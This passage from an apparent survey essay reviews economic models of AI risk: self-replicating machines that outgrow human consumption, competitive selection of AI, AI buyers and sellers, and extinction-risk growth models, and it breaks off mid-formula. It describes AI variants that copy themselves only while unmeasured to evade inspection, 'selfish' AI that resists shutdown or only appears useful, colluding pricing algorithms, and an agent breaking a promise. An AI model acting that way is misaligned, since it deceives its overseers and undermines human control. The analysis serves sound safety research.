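Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, the Chinese government tightly controls its economy, and the United States relies largely on voluntary rules. He expects their paths to diverge, with reversals and perhaps violent conflict. In the most extreme possibility, which he calls a social singularity, people react so strongly to the prospect of superintelligence that they redirect or stop its development before it arrives.

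This is a good objection to a smooth path, and it makes a global and permanent loss of control seem less inevitable, but it is a weaker objection to the mechanism. Jedlička concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, that the authorities may suppress a revolt, and that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. He doesn't estimate how likely any of the paths are.

Strikes and revolts also work because people are needed, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to change. A nurses' strike can close a hospital today, but it would have little effect on a hospital run by robots. A government needs willing soldiers to put down a revolt by force, unless it has machines that can do it. Resistance is therefore likely to achieve most while AI still needs people, and its lasting effect would depend on whether the rules people win by then survive once they can no longer strike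 for them.

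## Whether competition favours AI that serves humans

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents a model in which human consumption falls to zero even though people keep everything they own, no AI breaks the law, and companies still want human customers. Under these conditions, one would expect competition to favour AI that serves humans, because a firm can sell to people only if it makes something they want.

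### Machines that make machines

The model has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumption good that stands for everything people want. The supply of electricity is fixed. H units of hardware and E units of electricity produce F(H, E) units of output, which can become either consumption goods or new hardware. Production uses up the hardware, so the economy must replace all of it each period. People own the firms and the electricity and spend their whole income on consumption.

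Each firm runs one machine, whose software determines how to split the output. Ely and Szentes describe the software by a single number *h*, which is how many copies the machine makes of itself, software included, before it turns the remaining output into consumption goods. The firm decides only how much electricity the machine gets, so people can still unplug any machine, which Ely and Szentes call a best-case assumption. The literal case is robots that build robots, but they also have in mind AI that helps train more AI.

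A machine with an *h* of 1 replaces itself exactly and leaves the rest of its output for people. If an error changes *h* to 1.1, the machine makes 10% more copies of itself and correspondingly fewer goods. This can happen even if the machine has no wish to survive and no hostility to humans.

To put numbers on this, suppose that output is

F(H, E) = 3HE/(H + E)

and that E is fixed at 1. (This formula breaks one of the paper's technical conditions, because the first machine adds 3 units of output per unit of hardware and not an unlimited amount, but it leads to the same kinds of equilibrium.) Consumption is output minus the hardware that the economy must replace, or 3H/(H + 1) − H. It is highest when one more machine would add exactly one unit of output, 3/(H + 1)² = 1, which gives 0.73 machines. The largest number of machines that the electricity can sustain is the one at which they use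 all their output to replace themselves, 3H/(H + 1) = H, which gives 2.

| | Efficient economy | Machines make only machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines | 0.73 | 2 |
| Electricity per machine | 1.37 | 0.5 |
| Output per machine | 1.73 | 1 |
| Total output | 1.27 | 2 |
| Human consumption | 0.54 | 0 |
| Price of electricity | 0.54 | 0 |

People own all the electricity in both columns. In the earlier land example, people who owned the scarce resource collected rent however many machines there were. Here the rent disappears, because nobody can use the electricity to make anything a person would pay for. Total output still rises, as it did in the land example, by more than half.

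### What buyers can see

Ely and Szentes use a test from evolutionary biology to find out which economy would last. They start with an equilibrium in which every machine replaces itself one for one, then add machines with different software, too few to affect prices. The equilibrium is unstable if the new machines multiply faster than the others, and stable if they die out or remain negligible. The result depends on what buyers know about the software.

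If buyers can read the software, machines with different software trade at different prices. Suppose the market pays nothing for a machine with an *h* above 1. A firm that ran a machine with an *h* of 1.1 on the usual amount of electricity would get 1.1 worthless copies and 0.63 units of goods, and pay 0.73 for electricity. It would lose 0.1, so it would leave the machine switched off and the variant would disappear. Stable efficient equilibria exist when software is fully visible (Theorem 1).

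Buyers who can tell which machines copy themselves too much must also pay less for them, or those machines will still spread. If every machine sold for 1, the same firm would earn 1.1 from the copies and 0.63 from the goods, exactly covering its costs of 1 for the machine and 0.73 for electricity. It would have no reason to switch the machine off, and the variant would spread.

If buyers can't see the software at all, all machines trade at one price, and there are two kinds of equilibrium, corresponding to the two columns of the table. The first welfare theorem fails because there is no separate market for each kind of software. In the efficient economy, a 1.1 machine gets the same electricity as the rest and makes 1.1 copies per generation. After 50 generations its line has multiplied about 117-fold, so a variant that began as one machine in 10,000 makes up more than 1 per cent of the total.

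In the other economy, each machine gets only enough electricity to produce one unit of output, so none can make more than one copy of itself. A machine with an *h* of 0.9 would make 0.1 units of goods for people and only 0.9 copies of itself. After 50 generations, its line would shrink to about half a per cent of its original size. The economy without human consumption is the only stable one, according to Theorem 2.

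In the case Ely and Szentes consider realistic, people buying a machine first see a noisy signal of how many copies its producer made, and prices can depend on that signal. According to Theorem 3, unless the signal is perfect, the only stable equilibrium is the one in which machines make only machines. Even a very accurate signal therefore leads to a quite different result from full visibility.

### How small variations escape the price mechanism

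The signal equals the true number of copies plus an error between −*a* and *a*. Since a standard machine makes one copy, its signal never exceeds 1 + *a*. A variant gives itself away only when its signal is higher than that. To be as hard on the variant as possible, suppose that buyers scrap every machine with such a signal. Each variant machine then leaves an average of

h · G(1 + a − h)

surviving copies, where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than *x*. If this number is above 1 for any *h*, the efficient equilibrium is unstable.

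Raising *h* slightly above 1 increases the number of copies in proportion. It also raises the risk of detection, but only by the probability that the error falls in a narrow band at the top of its range. Ely and Szentes assume that the error's probability density is continuous, so it falls to zero at the top of the range. The added risk is therefore tiny compared with the gain in copies when the increase in *h* is small enough.

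An example makes the sizes clearer. Let the largest error be 0.1, and let errors become steadily rarer from the middle of the range to the edges, so that their distribution forms a triangle:

| Copies made (*h*) | Share that escapes detection | Surviving copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 99.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 87.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 |

The market removes the variants that copy themselves 5 or 10 per cent too much, but does not remove the one that copies itself 1 per cent too much. That variant grows by half a per cent per generation, so it doubles in about 140 generations.

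Better measurement slows this a great deal. If the largest error is 0.01, the most successful variant makes only 1.0001 copies of itself per generation and needs almost 14,000 generations to double. Theorem 3 still classes both cases as equally unstable, because its stability test depends only on whether a variant grows, not on how fast. If a generation of machines lasts a year, good measurement protects people for longer than civilisation has existed, but if it lasts a minute, the variant doubles in about ten days. A minute is hardly realistic for machines that have to build hardware, but it may be possible for software that spreads over existing hardware.

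The theorem also depends on the shape of the errors. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 are equally likely, a variant with an excess of 1 per cent gives a signal above the limit for a standard machine 5 per cent of the time. If buyers scrap every suspicious machine, the variant leaves 0.96 surviving copies and dies out. It survives if the errors are bell-shaped, because buyers in the model are certain that every machine is standard until they see proof that it isn't. Bell-shaped errors have no upper limit, so a standard machine could produce any signal, and buyers never mark a machine down, however narrow the bell curve. Real buyers would presumably get suspicious sooner.

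### Audits, recalls and liability

The theorem's mathematics is sound, but several assumptions make the variant's life easier than it would be in a real economy.

Random copying errors are probably the easiest kind of variation to catch. A computer can compare a copied program with the original and detect a change to a single bit, which nobody can do for every new cell in biology. A manufacturer that checked each copy this way would find a tiny variation as easily as a large one. This check doesn't work when AI systems train new systems, because the new system is supposed to differ from the old one and there is no master copy. The argument is therefore weaker for copying, which is the case the model describes, than for retraining.

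Exact copying also helps the inspectors. In the model, a suspicious signal affects only the machines that show it. But if one machine turns out to be faulty, every machine in its line has the same fault, and an authority with good records could recall them all. In the example with triangular errors, each machine with an excess of 1 per cent has only a 0.5 per cent chance of being detected. For a line of 1,000 such machines, the chance that none is detected is less than 1 per cent, so the variant can stay hidden only while it is rare.

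Such a recall requires knowing which machine came from which. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents currently have no identity and registration system like those for people and companies. They discuss two ways of holding someone responsible. One is to register each agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does. But the law rarely makes people liable for harm they couldn't foresee or prevent, and a slight excess of copying is hard to foresee. The other is to treat the agent as a legal person that can be sued, which would require it to own assets a court can seize. AI systems would then own capital, with the consequences for human incomes already described.

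Records also have drawbacks. If one accidental breach puts an agent on a permanent blacklist, the market may lose a useful supplier, and the records are useless if an agent can falsify its history. Hadfield and Koh also suggest licences for particular kinds of work. But regulators can't replicate the largest models in their own laboratories, and the data and training procedures they would need to see are trade secrets. Even if regulators had a right of access, Hadfield and Koh expect some firms would manipulate what they share, as banks have done with stress tests.

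Liability could still change the outcome in Ely and Szentes's economy. A firm there has no reason to inspect its machine, since the extra copies can earn as much as the missing goods would have. If the firm had to pay for the harm the copies later did, inspecting the machine might be worth the cost.

In the model, people also have no use for electricity except to run machines. If they could heat their homes with it, they wouldn't sell it for nothing, and firms couldn't afford to run machines that make only machines. Consumption would then fall to whatever people could manage without machines, which might be very little. People would presumably also notice the decline. If every machine in the efficient economy had an *h* of 1.1 and firms kept running them all, consumption would first drop from 0.54 to 0.46, then reach zero about nine generations later. A government would have some time to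 act, though less if generations were only days apart.

Finally, each machine in the model follows a fixed rule. Ely and Szentes expect more flexible software to make matters worse, because it would have more ways to spread. A variant might make extra copies only when nobody is measuring. But flexibility could also help humans, because a capable AI that wanted to serve people would want its copies to do the same, and could check them more carefully than any buyer. Whether flexible software helps or harms people depends on its goals, which the model replaces with the number *h*.

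### Breeding and natural selection

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes a broader evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which AI systems compete with one another and with humans directly. In Ely and Szentes's model, by contrast, machines help people produce things, and nobody competes with a machine for a job or for power.

The argument starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or biological reproduction. Web browsers meet them, since developers copy successful features and users abandon browsers that lack them. AI systems will meet them too if there are many different ones and developers build new versions from those that did well.

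Hendrycks next argues that competition would favour selfish AI, by which he means AI whose behaviour helps its own information to spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. A company might tell one AI never to break the law and another not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options and will sometimes earn more. An AI that is hard to switch off is likely to stay in use longer, and one that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is. Companies and armies that refuse to use such systems would lose to those that do. Since Hendrycks expects AI to surpass humans at practically everything, he thinks the successful systems would eventually have little reason to keep humans in control.

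He cites the path from Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to large language models as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Programmers could inspect Deep Blue's rules. AlphaZero, a later program, learned by playing against itself, and language models acquired abilities that their developers hadn't expected. This history shows that buyers and researchers accepted less transparency in return for better performance, but not that the more successful systems were more selfish. It still matters for Ely and Szentes's model, where the outcome depends on how well buyers can see inside a machine. If competition keeps favouring opaque systems, the signal buyers receive will stay noisy.

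*The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, argues that natural selection is the wrong comparison. People choose which AI systems to build and copy, and they can select for obedience and lack of aggression, much as breeders produced tame animals from wild ones. So even a ruthless market would not necessarily favour selfish traits. The reply accepts Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

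Ely and Szentes's economy combines selection by people, as on a farm, with natural selection, as in the wild. Firms select machines to make goods for people, but they fail because their measurements are imprecise and because a machine, once it has power, copies itself before doing anything else. A cattle breeder also measures imprecisely, but she decides which animals breed. Human control over copying might therefore protect people even if nobody could fully understand the software. But competition could push firms to give up that control, just as Kulveit and colleagues expect it to displace human decision-making in general.

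Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. He proposes careful design of AI systems' motives, inspection of their internal workings, regulation, and institutions in which AI systems restrain one another. He also notes that worldwide coordination could reduce the competition that drives selection. His argument gives reasons to expect change in a certain direction, but it has no equation for how strong selection pressure is compared with these measures, so it can't be used to calculate how likely humans are to lose control.

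### AI agents as buyers

So far the buyers have been people, who know what they want even if they can't see what a machine will do. Hadfield and Koh consider markets where AI agents also do the shopping. These agents can easily compare prices and products, which should make markets more efficient. But nobody can fully specify their preferences, so an AI shopper will sometimes choose wrongly. This harms its owner directly, and if many AI shoppers make mistakes, prices no longer reflect what people want and firms produce the wrong things.

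The second problem disappears if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Suppose each of 10,000 AI shoppers misjudges the value of a product by about 10 per cent. If the mistakes are independent, the average is off by only about 0.1 per cent. If all the shoppers are copies of one model with the same bias, the average is off by 10 per cent, and adding more shoppers doesn't reduce the error. Hadfield and Koh give the US "Flash Crash" of 2010, which erased about a trillion dollars of market value within 15 minutes, as a case where automated traders probably made a shock worse.

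Sellers can also use AI. In experiments, independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and Hadfield and Koh cite similar evidence from German petrol stations after 2017. One explanation is that the programs stop trying lower prices too early. Mistakes by AI shoppers, however, can benefit people. In a model by Koh and Dai, distorted choices lead a seller with market power to lower its prices, and consumers can gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the mistakes. Whether the overall effect on human welfare is good or bad therefore depends on the market.

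*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether humans would buy from powerful AI at all. In its model, a fixed stock of money circulates among agents who each spend it in fixed proportions. Someone who buys from an AI gets a better product but may never get the money back. With two agents, neither buys from the other in any equilibrium unless both get at least twice as much benefit from a dollar spent on the other as from a dollar spent on themselves. With two powerful AI agents and two humans, where the AI agents supply better products to everyone, the humans end up trading only with each other and the AI agents do the same, so the superintelligence contributes nothing to human welfare.

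*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) gives a small example. A person can spend her one unit of wealth on the AI and get a benefit of 100, or on another person and get 5. The AI never buys from humans, whereas the other person will spend the unit on her in the next period. By trading with each other, the two people can each get 5 every second period forever. The first person will choose the AI unless she is patient, with a discount factor above about 0.975.

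These results depend on a fixed stock of money. In a real economy, people could earn or borrow more, and the AI's prices could fall. The more important assumption is that the AI needs nothing from humans and leaves their property alone, which makes it useless to them but harmless. In Ely and Szentes's model, by contrast, people supply the one input that machines need and end up with nothing.

### Experiments with economies of AI agents

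Researchers have begun to test what AI agents do when they can trade with each other. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) built 24 small worlds with six agents each, half of them running on GPT models and half on DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day to stay active and 0.08 for each model call, and dropped out when it had none left. Agents could earn energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. There were three puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could also send messages, give energy away and elect a leader, but nobody told them to trade or cooperate.

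In the 12 main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers and some loans, though in two of these worlds they made none. Some transfers kept other agents running. Of the 34 transfers to agents who couldn't pay the next day's charge, 32 gave the recipient enough to pay it. In an additional world without puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages but made no transfers.

The main comparison was between elected leaders with real power and figureheads. In half of the 12 worlds, the leader decided who got the puzzles. In the other half, the system assigned them at random. Real power increased inequality, measured as the average of the Gini coefficients for work and energy, by 0.085, and leaders gave themselves more work. But worlds with powerful leaders also had fewer days when work went unassigned, and the longest time an agent went without work was shorter. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle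 in return for support, won the election, gave the work to others and later admitted breaking the promise.

Zhang and Shang also changed the wording and the rules separately, and found that the agents' behaviour depended more on what the rules allowed than on the wording. When they removed the instruction to survive or replaced political terms with neutral ones, the agents behaved much as before. When they removed the consequences of running out of energy, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four matched worlds, but the agents kept competing for control of the work.

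This is weak evidence because there were only six worlds on each side. A difference in inequality this large would arise by chance with probability 0.025, exactly the limit the researchers had set in advance, and the effect was more than twice as large for GPT as for DeepSeek. The agents weren't superintelligent and may have imitated the human politics in their training data. They also couldn't copy themselves, so the experiment doesn't test Ely and Szentes's argument or Hendrycks's, and no humans lived on what the agents produced. A closer test would let agents build their successors, vary how well buyers could inspect them, and measure how much output still reached people after many generations.

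## Growth models that include human extinction

In the models described so far, if people die out, it is because they can't afford to live or because something stronger takes what they have. A few growth economists instead treat extinction as a chance event that ends everyone's consumption at once. In *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, Growiec (2024) called existential risk a "blind spot for growth economics" and named only three exceptions.

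These economists usually imagine a social planner, a single decision-maker who wants expected welfare to be as high as possible. If being dead counts as zero, then

expected welfare = (chance that humanity survives) × (welfare if it does)

AI that speeds up growth raises the second term. If it might also kill everyone, it lowers the first.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

The best-known model of this trade-off comes from Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, supposes that society can run an advanced AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate *g* while the AI runs, and each year brings a risk δ of extinction. The planner chooses T to maximise

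e^(−δT) · u(c₀ · e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today and *u* is the utility people get from consumption. Running the AI slightly longer puts all of u(c) at risk with probability δ, and adds growth worth g · c · u′(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal, which gives

u(c) / (c · u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly 250,000 dollars and average consumption is about 40,000 dollars. With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent a year, the right side is 10. The planner therefore runs the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

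How long that takes depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. More sharply curved utility has a ceiling that even infinite consumption can't exceed. A number γ measures the curvature, with 1 for logarithmic utility:

| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
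| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the risk is 2 per cent a year, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature of the utility function. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

He also points out that rich and poor people would disagree about the gamble. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. That person would accept the 2 per cent risk that an average American would refuse.

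### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, society either adopts the AI and faces a single, immediate risk of extinction, or continues without it. Adoption raises annual growth from 2 to 10 per cent. When γ is 2, the future is worth 325 units of welfare without the AI and 342 with it, so adoption is worthwhile at an extinction risk of up to 4.9 per cent. Even infinite consumption, starting immediately, would raise welfare only to 350 units and the acceptable risk to 7.1 per cent.

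Now suppose that the AI also finds cures that halve the death rate, so that life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years. The future with 10 per cent growth is then worth 458 units, and the planner accepts a 29 per cent risk of extinction. People who are already well off gain little from consuming more, but extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. The highest acceptable risks are:

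| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Caring more about the distant future can make a planner more or less cautious, depending on whether AI extends lifespans. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, lower discounting reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lifespans stay the same. If the AI halves the death rate, lower discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation also lives longer. Part of this gain comes from a larger population, since the birth rate in the model doesn't change. The planner also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of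 people. Jones notes that many people would disagree, which could justify accepting less risk.

All these figures assume that the survivors receive the growth. The model has no outcome in which humans live but lose their share of the economy, although several of the models described earlier produce one. Suppose instead that the AI can't kill anyone but might permanently leave people with half of what they consume today. With γ at 2 and no change in lifespans, that future is worth 250 units, and the planner should reject the AI if the chance of it is above 18 per cent.

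### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop the AI. US government agencies value a life at around 10 million dollars when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If spending could remove the risk entirely, this would justify spending more than 5 per cent of GDP a year for two decades. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 per cent.

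Money probably can't remove the whole risk, so the model includes how well spending works. If *s* is the share of income that society spends on safety, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · V

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption. With 0.01 for η, 1 per cent for δ and 180 for V, the right side is 1.8 per cent.

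In the main calculation, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk over the next decade. Unlimited spending could remove half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If they count for as much as everyone alive today, using a cautious estimate of how good their lives would be, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

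Jones also drew 10 million random combinations of the inputs, with the risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the combinations. Spending nothing is best, for example, if the risk is 0.1 per cent and the other inputs keep their central values, or if the risk is 1 per cent and spending could remove only a tenth of it.

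That third reflects the ranges Jones chose, so it doesn't mean there is a one in three chance that safety spending is a waste. Nobody has measured how much spending a year's GDP on safety would reduce the risk. His range for the risk is also low compared with expert opinion. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. When he lets the risk go up to 10 per cent, average spending rises to 20.7 per cent of GDP. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying he can't give the exact right number.

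### Four probabilities and five ways to fail

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the probability of disaster into parts. Let p₁ be the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives within some period, and p₂ the chance that it then takes over the important decisions. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a chance p₄ that the AI is not corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong. Then

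p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 10 per cent, p(doom) is 0.2 per cent. It rises to 19 per cent if they are all 50 per cent, and to 80 per cent if they are all 90 per cent. People can use the formula to find where they disagree, but not to determine which values are right. Growiec and Prettner don't estimate the four probabilities, but they report that experts' guesses at p(doom) range from zero, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100 per cent, for Yudkowsky.

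They also describe five ways in which an AI in charge could end humanity:

- It may want something unrelated to human consumption, such as paperclips.
- Its measure of human welfare may leave out a necessity such as oxygen or fresh water.
- Its measure may include something lethal, such as a new addictive drug.
- It may ignore side effects of growth that slowly become more dangerous.
- It may stop working after people have come to depend on it.

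In the first three cases, people die either as soon as the AI takes over or when it acquires some new technology, and the economists choose the date. The models of conflict described earlier cover why an AI would have such goals and whether it could do better by trading.

Growiec and Prettner then ask when a planner would still want the AI. In one set of results, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, and the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent a year:

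| | Logarithmic utility | Curvature of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.001% |
| Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | 42 years after takeover | 379 years after takeover |

They consider the second column realistic and conclude that a planner would rarely want such an AI. But their limit of one in 100,000 is thousands of times stricter than the 4.9 per cent that Jones found with the same curvature. The main reason seems to be that people in their model start far above subsistence, the level at which utility is zero. Their published results imply a starting point of about 47,000 times subsistence, so for someone who consumes 47,000 dollars a year, subsistence would be about one dollar. With a curvature of 2, this starting point makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones values it at 6 years.

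If people start at seven times subsistence, the value of life is the same as in Jones's model. Growiec and Prettner's equations then give a highest acceptable risk of 7.8 per cent instead of 0.001 per cent, and certain extinction becomes acceptable after 85 years instead of 379. Their strictest results therefore depend mostly on a choice of scale.

Their case for spending on safety is more robust. Under logarithmic utility, the planner would permanently give up 87.5 per cent of annual consumption to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to about 80 per cent. Consumption growing by 30 per cent a year would return to its starting level in about seven years, so the sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, provided that the growth reaches people.

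### Whether faster growth is safer

In both of Jones's growth models, a society that rejects AI is perfectly safe. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a world that already has dangerous technology, so stopping technological progress is risky too. They give two reasons why faster progress might lower the total risk.

One way faster technological progress can reduce the risk of extinction is by shortening the time society spends at each level of technology. Suppose that a weapon exists for 100 years before anyone develops a reliable defence, and that the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year until then. The total risk is 9.5 per cent. If all technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the total risk is 4.9 per cent.

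The second reason is that people will give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern that economists call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safer period forward but can also increase the annual risk before then, a trade-off that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes.

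Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the annual risk of extinction keeps falling fast enough. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year makes extinction certain eventually. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every 50 years, humanity has a 93 per cent chance of never dying out from this cause.

In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Faster progress makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it society has to choose between wealth and safety.

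The argument about time spent at each level applies to speeding up technology as a whole, including defences, so it doesn't show that faster AI development is safer. Speeding up AI alone might bring the danger forward without the defences. And if each new system is dangerous mainly when somebody first builds and tests it, doubling the pace also doubles the annual risk. In the example, 50 years at 0.2 per cent a year again add up to about 9.5 per cent. If developers also test less in their hurry, the total goes up.

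The Kuznets curve also requires that the people who want safety control the money. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI in charge might never spend anything on safety if its goals became fixed before anyone recognised the danger. If AI systems owned most of the capital, rising output wouldn't give humans more to spend on safety.

Jones's models leave out the option of slowing AI down until it is safer. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds this option as a pause. Houlden later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version a pause is optimal for some input values.

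Cutting research may buy less time than one would expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for the delay:

e^(γt′) − 1 = M · (e^(γt) − 1)

Here *t* is the time until AI reaches some level of capability at full speed, *t′* is the time it takes after the cut, M is the factor by which the cut slows progress, and γ (unrelated to utility here) is the growth rate of effective research effort. If γ is 50 per cent a year and the level is five years away, halving the speed of progress delays it by only about 16 months. Most of the progress comes in the final years, when there is so much more research that even at half speed it soon makes up the lost progress. How much safer the world would be after those 16 months depends on how productive safety research is, which is also uncertain.

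### The argument in public policy

In May 2026, the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh drew policy advice from this work in *The economics of human extinction*, a lecture at the University of Tasmania that the Australian Treasury published. He writes the probability of extinction as a function of two stocks: dangerous capability, which grows with more powerful AI models, and defensive capacity, which grows with alignment research, testing and institutions that can delay a release.

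Leigh argues that markets and governments build up capability too quickly and defence too slowly. A company earns money from a more powerful model, but most of the benefit of making it safe goes to others. Countries can wait for one another to pay for safety. People who aren't yet born have no vote, and a government that prevents a disaster has little evidence to show that it did. He wants governments to assess how each new technology affects the annual risk of extinction, as well as jobs and growth.

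Leigh cites Jones's estimate that the best level of spending to reduce AI risk, averaged across simulations, is more than 8 per cent of GDP. For the size of the risk, he relies on surveys of experts and on the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six, including about 10 percentage points from AI. Leigh warns that the true risk may differ from any estimate, and that nobody may be able to specify the probabilities at all. He considers this a reason to do more, because humanity couldn't learn from such a catastrophe and try again. His argument doesn't extend to uncertainty about whether a safety measure works, because in Jones's model it can be best to spend nothing when spending has too little effect.

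### Valuing a risk and predicting it

None of these models predicts whether AI will kill everyone. Economists supply the probability of extinction as an input, or something equally hard to measure, such as the effect of safety spending. Jones says the answer to his question depends on parameters that economists can't quantify precisely.

One can defend this as a sensible division of labour. A patient can decide that she will have an operation only if the chance of dying from it is below 2 per cent. Her rule may be sound even if she doesn't know the chance, because the surgeon can tell her. Similarly, economists know something about how people trade money against the risk of death, and they can leave the technical forecast to people who study AI.

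A rule can also settle a decision when forecasts disagree. Suppose credible estimates of the risk run from 5 to 20 per cent and γ is 3. Anywhere in that range, a planner in Jones's second model who expects 10 per cent growth should reject the AI if lifespans stay the same and accept it if the AI halves the death rate. In this case, finding out what AI could do for medicine would be more useful than narrowing down the risk.

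The defence of these models is weaker when their answer changes within the range of risk estimates. Under logarithmic utility, a rise in the annual risk of extinction from 1 to 2 per cent changes the best policy from using AI for 40 years to not using it at all. There are no records of earlier superintelligences from which to estimate the risk. The risk is also not fixed, because it depends on how carefully developers work and on whether AI systems would gain by harming people.

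A rule for what a planner should do doesn't predict what people will do. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, an online commentary, assumes that society can decide collectively about AI and calls this "a big if". Growiec and Prettner suggest that the choice may be made by the heads of a few AI companies, who may be unusually willing to take risks or feel forced to by competition. If the acceptable risk were 2 per cent and the actual risk 10 per cent, society should not build the AI, but a company might build it anyway and expose everyone to the 10 per cent risk.

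## From income to welfare: who counts and what is good for them

The growth models that include extinction measure welfare by how many people are alive, how long they live and how much they consume. Even if an economist forecast all of this correctly, and found that everyone would survive with ten times today's income, she wouldn't know how good that future would be. AI systems might be consuming too, and she would have to decide whether that makes the future better. They might also have shaped what people want, so that people could get what they want without being better off. Income also leaves out what people get from work besides pay.

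### AI systems as consumers

National accountants treat the same purchase differently depending on who makes it. Electricity is consumption when a household buys it, but when a factory buys it, it is a cost of making whatever the factory sells, so accountants don't count it separately. Electricity for an AI system that a company owns is also a production cost. If the system owned itself and paid for power out of its earnings, an accountant could treat it as a household, and measured consumption would rise although nothing physical had changed.

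In the earlier example of land and machines, the number of machines rises from 400 to 1,600 as the land passes from people to machines. Consumption falls from 100 to zero if only human spending counts, but doubles from 200 to 400 if machine upkeep counts as well.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* uses an "identity parameter", λ, to state how much the AI side is worth. Welfare is the discounted sum, over all future time, of

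U(C) + λ · V(X)

where U(C) is the utility of human consumption and V(X) is the utility of the resources that AI diverts to itself. The parameter runs from 0 to 1. At 0, which the paper calls the parasite view, those resources are simply lost. At 1, the successor view, AI systems are humanity's descendants and the resources are their inheritance. Human consumption could then fall to zero without making the outcome bad, as long as the AI systems got enough utility in return.

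Suppose that path A gives humans 10 units of utility and AI none, while path B gives humans 4 and AI 20. If λ is the weight given to AI utility, path B is worth 4 + 20λ, so it ranks above path A when λ exceeds 0.3. Two economists could agree on every number in both forecasts and still disagree about which future is better, because they weight AI utility differently. An economist who adds up everybody's utility and compares 24 with 10 has set λ to 1, perhaps without noticing.

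Even if people agreed on λ, nobody knows how to compare a unit of AI utility with a unit of human utility. If the AI activity on path B were worth 40 units instead of 20, the threshold for λ would be 0.15. If it were worth 5, path B could never overtake path A, since 4 + 5λ is at most 9.

The paper also defines X more narrowly than one might expect. It is not everything that AI systems spend, but

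X = (1 − τ) · (1 − s) · L

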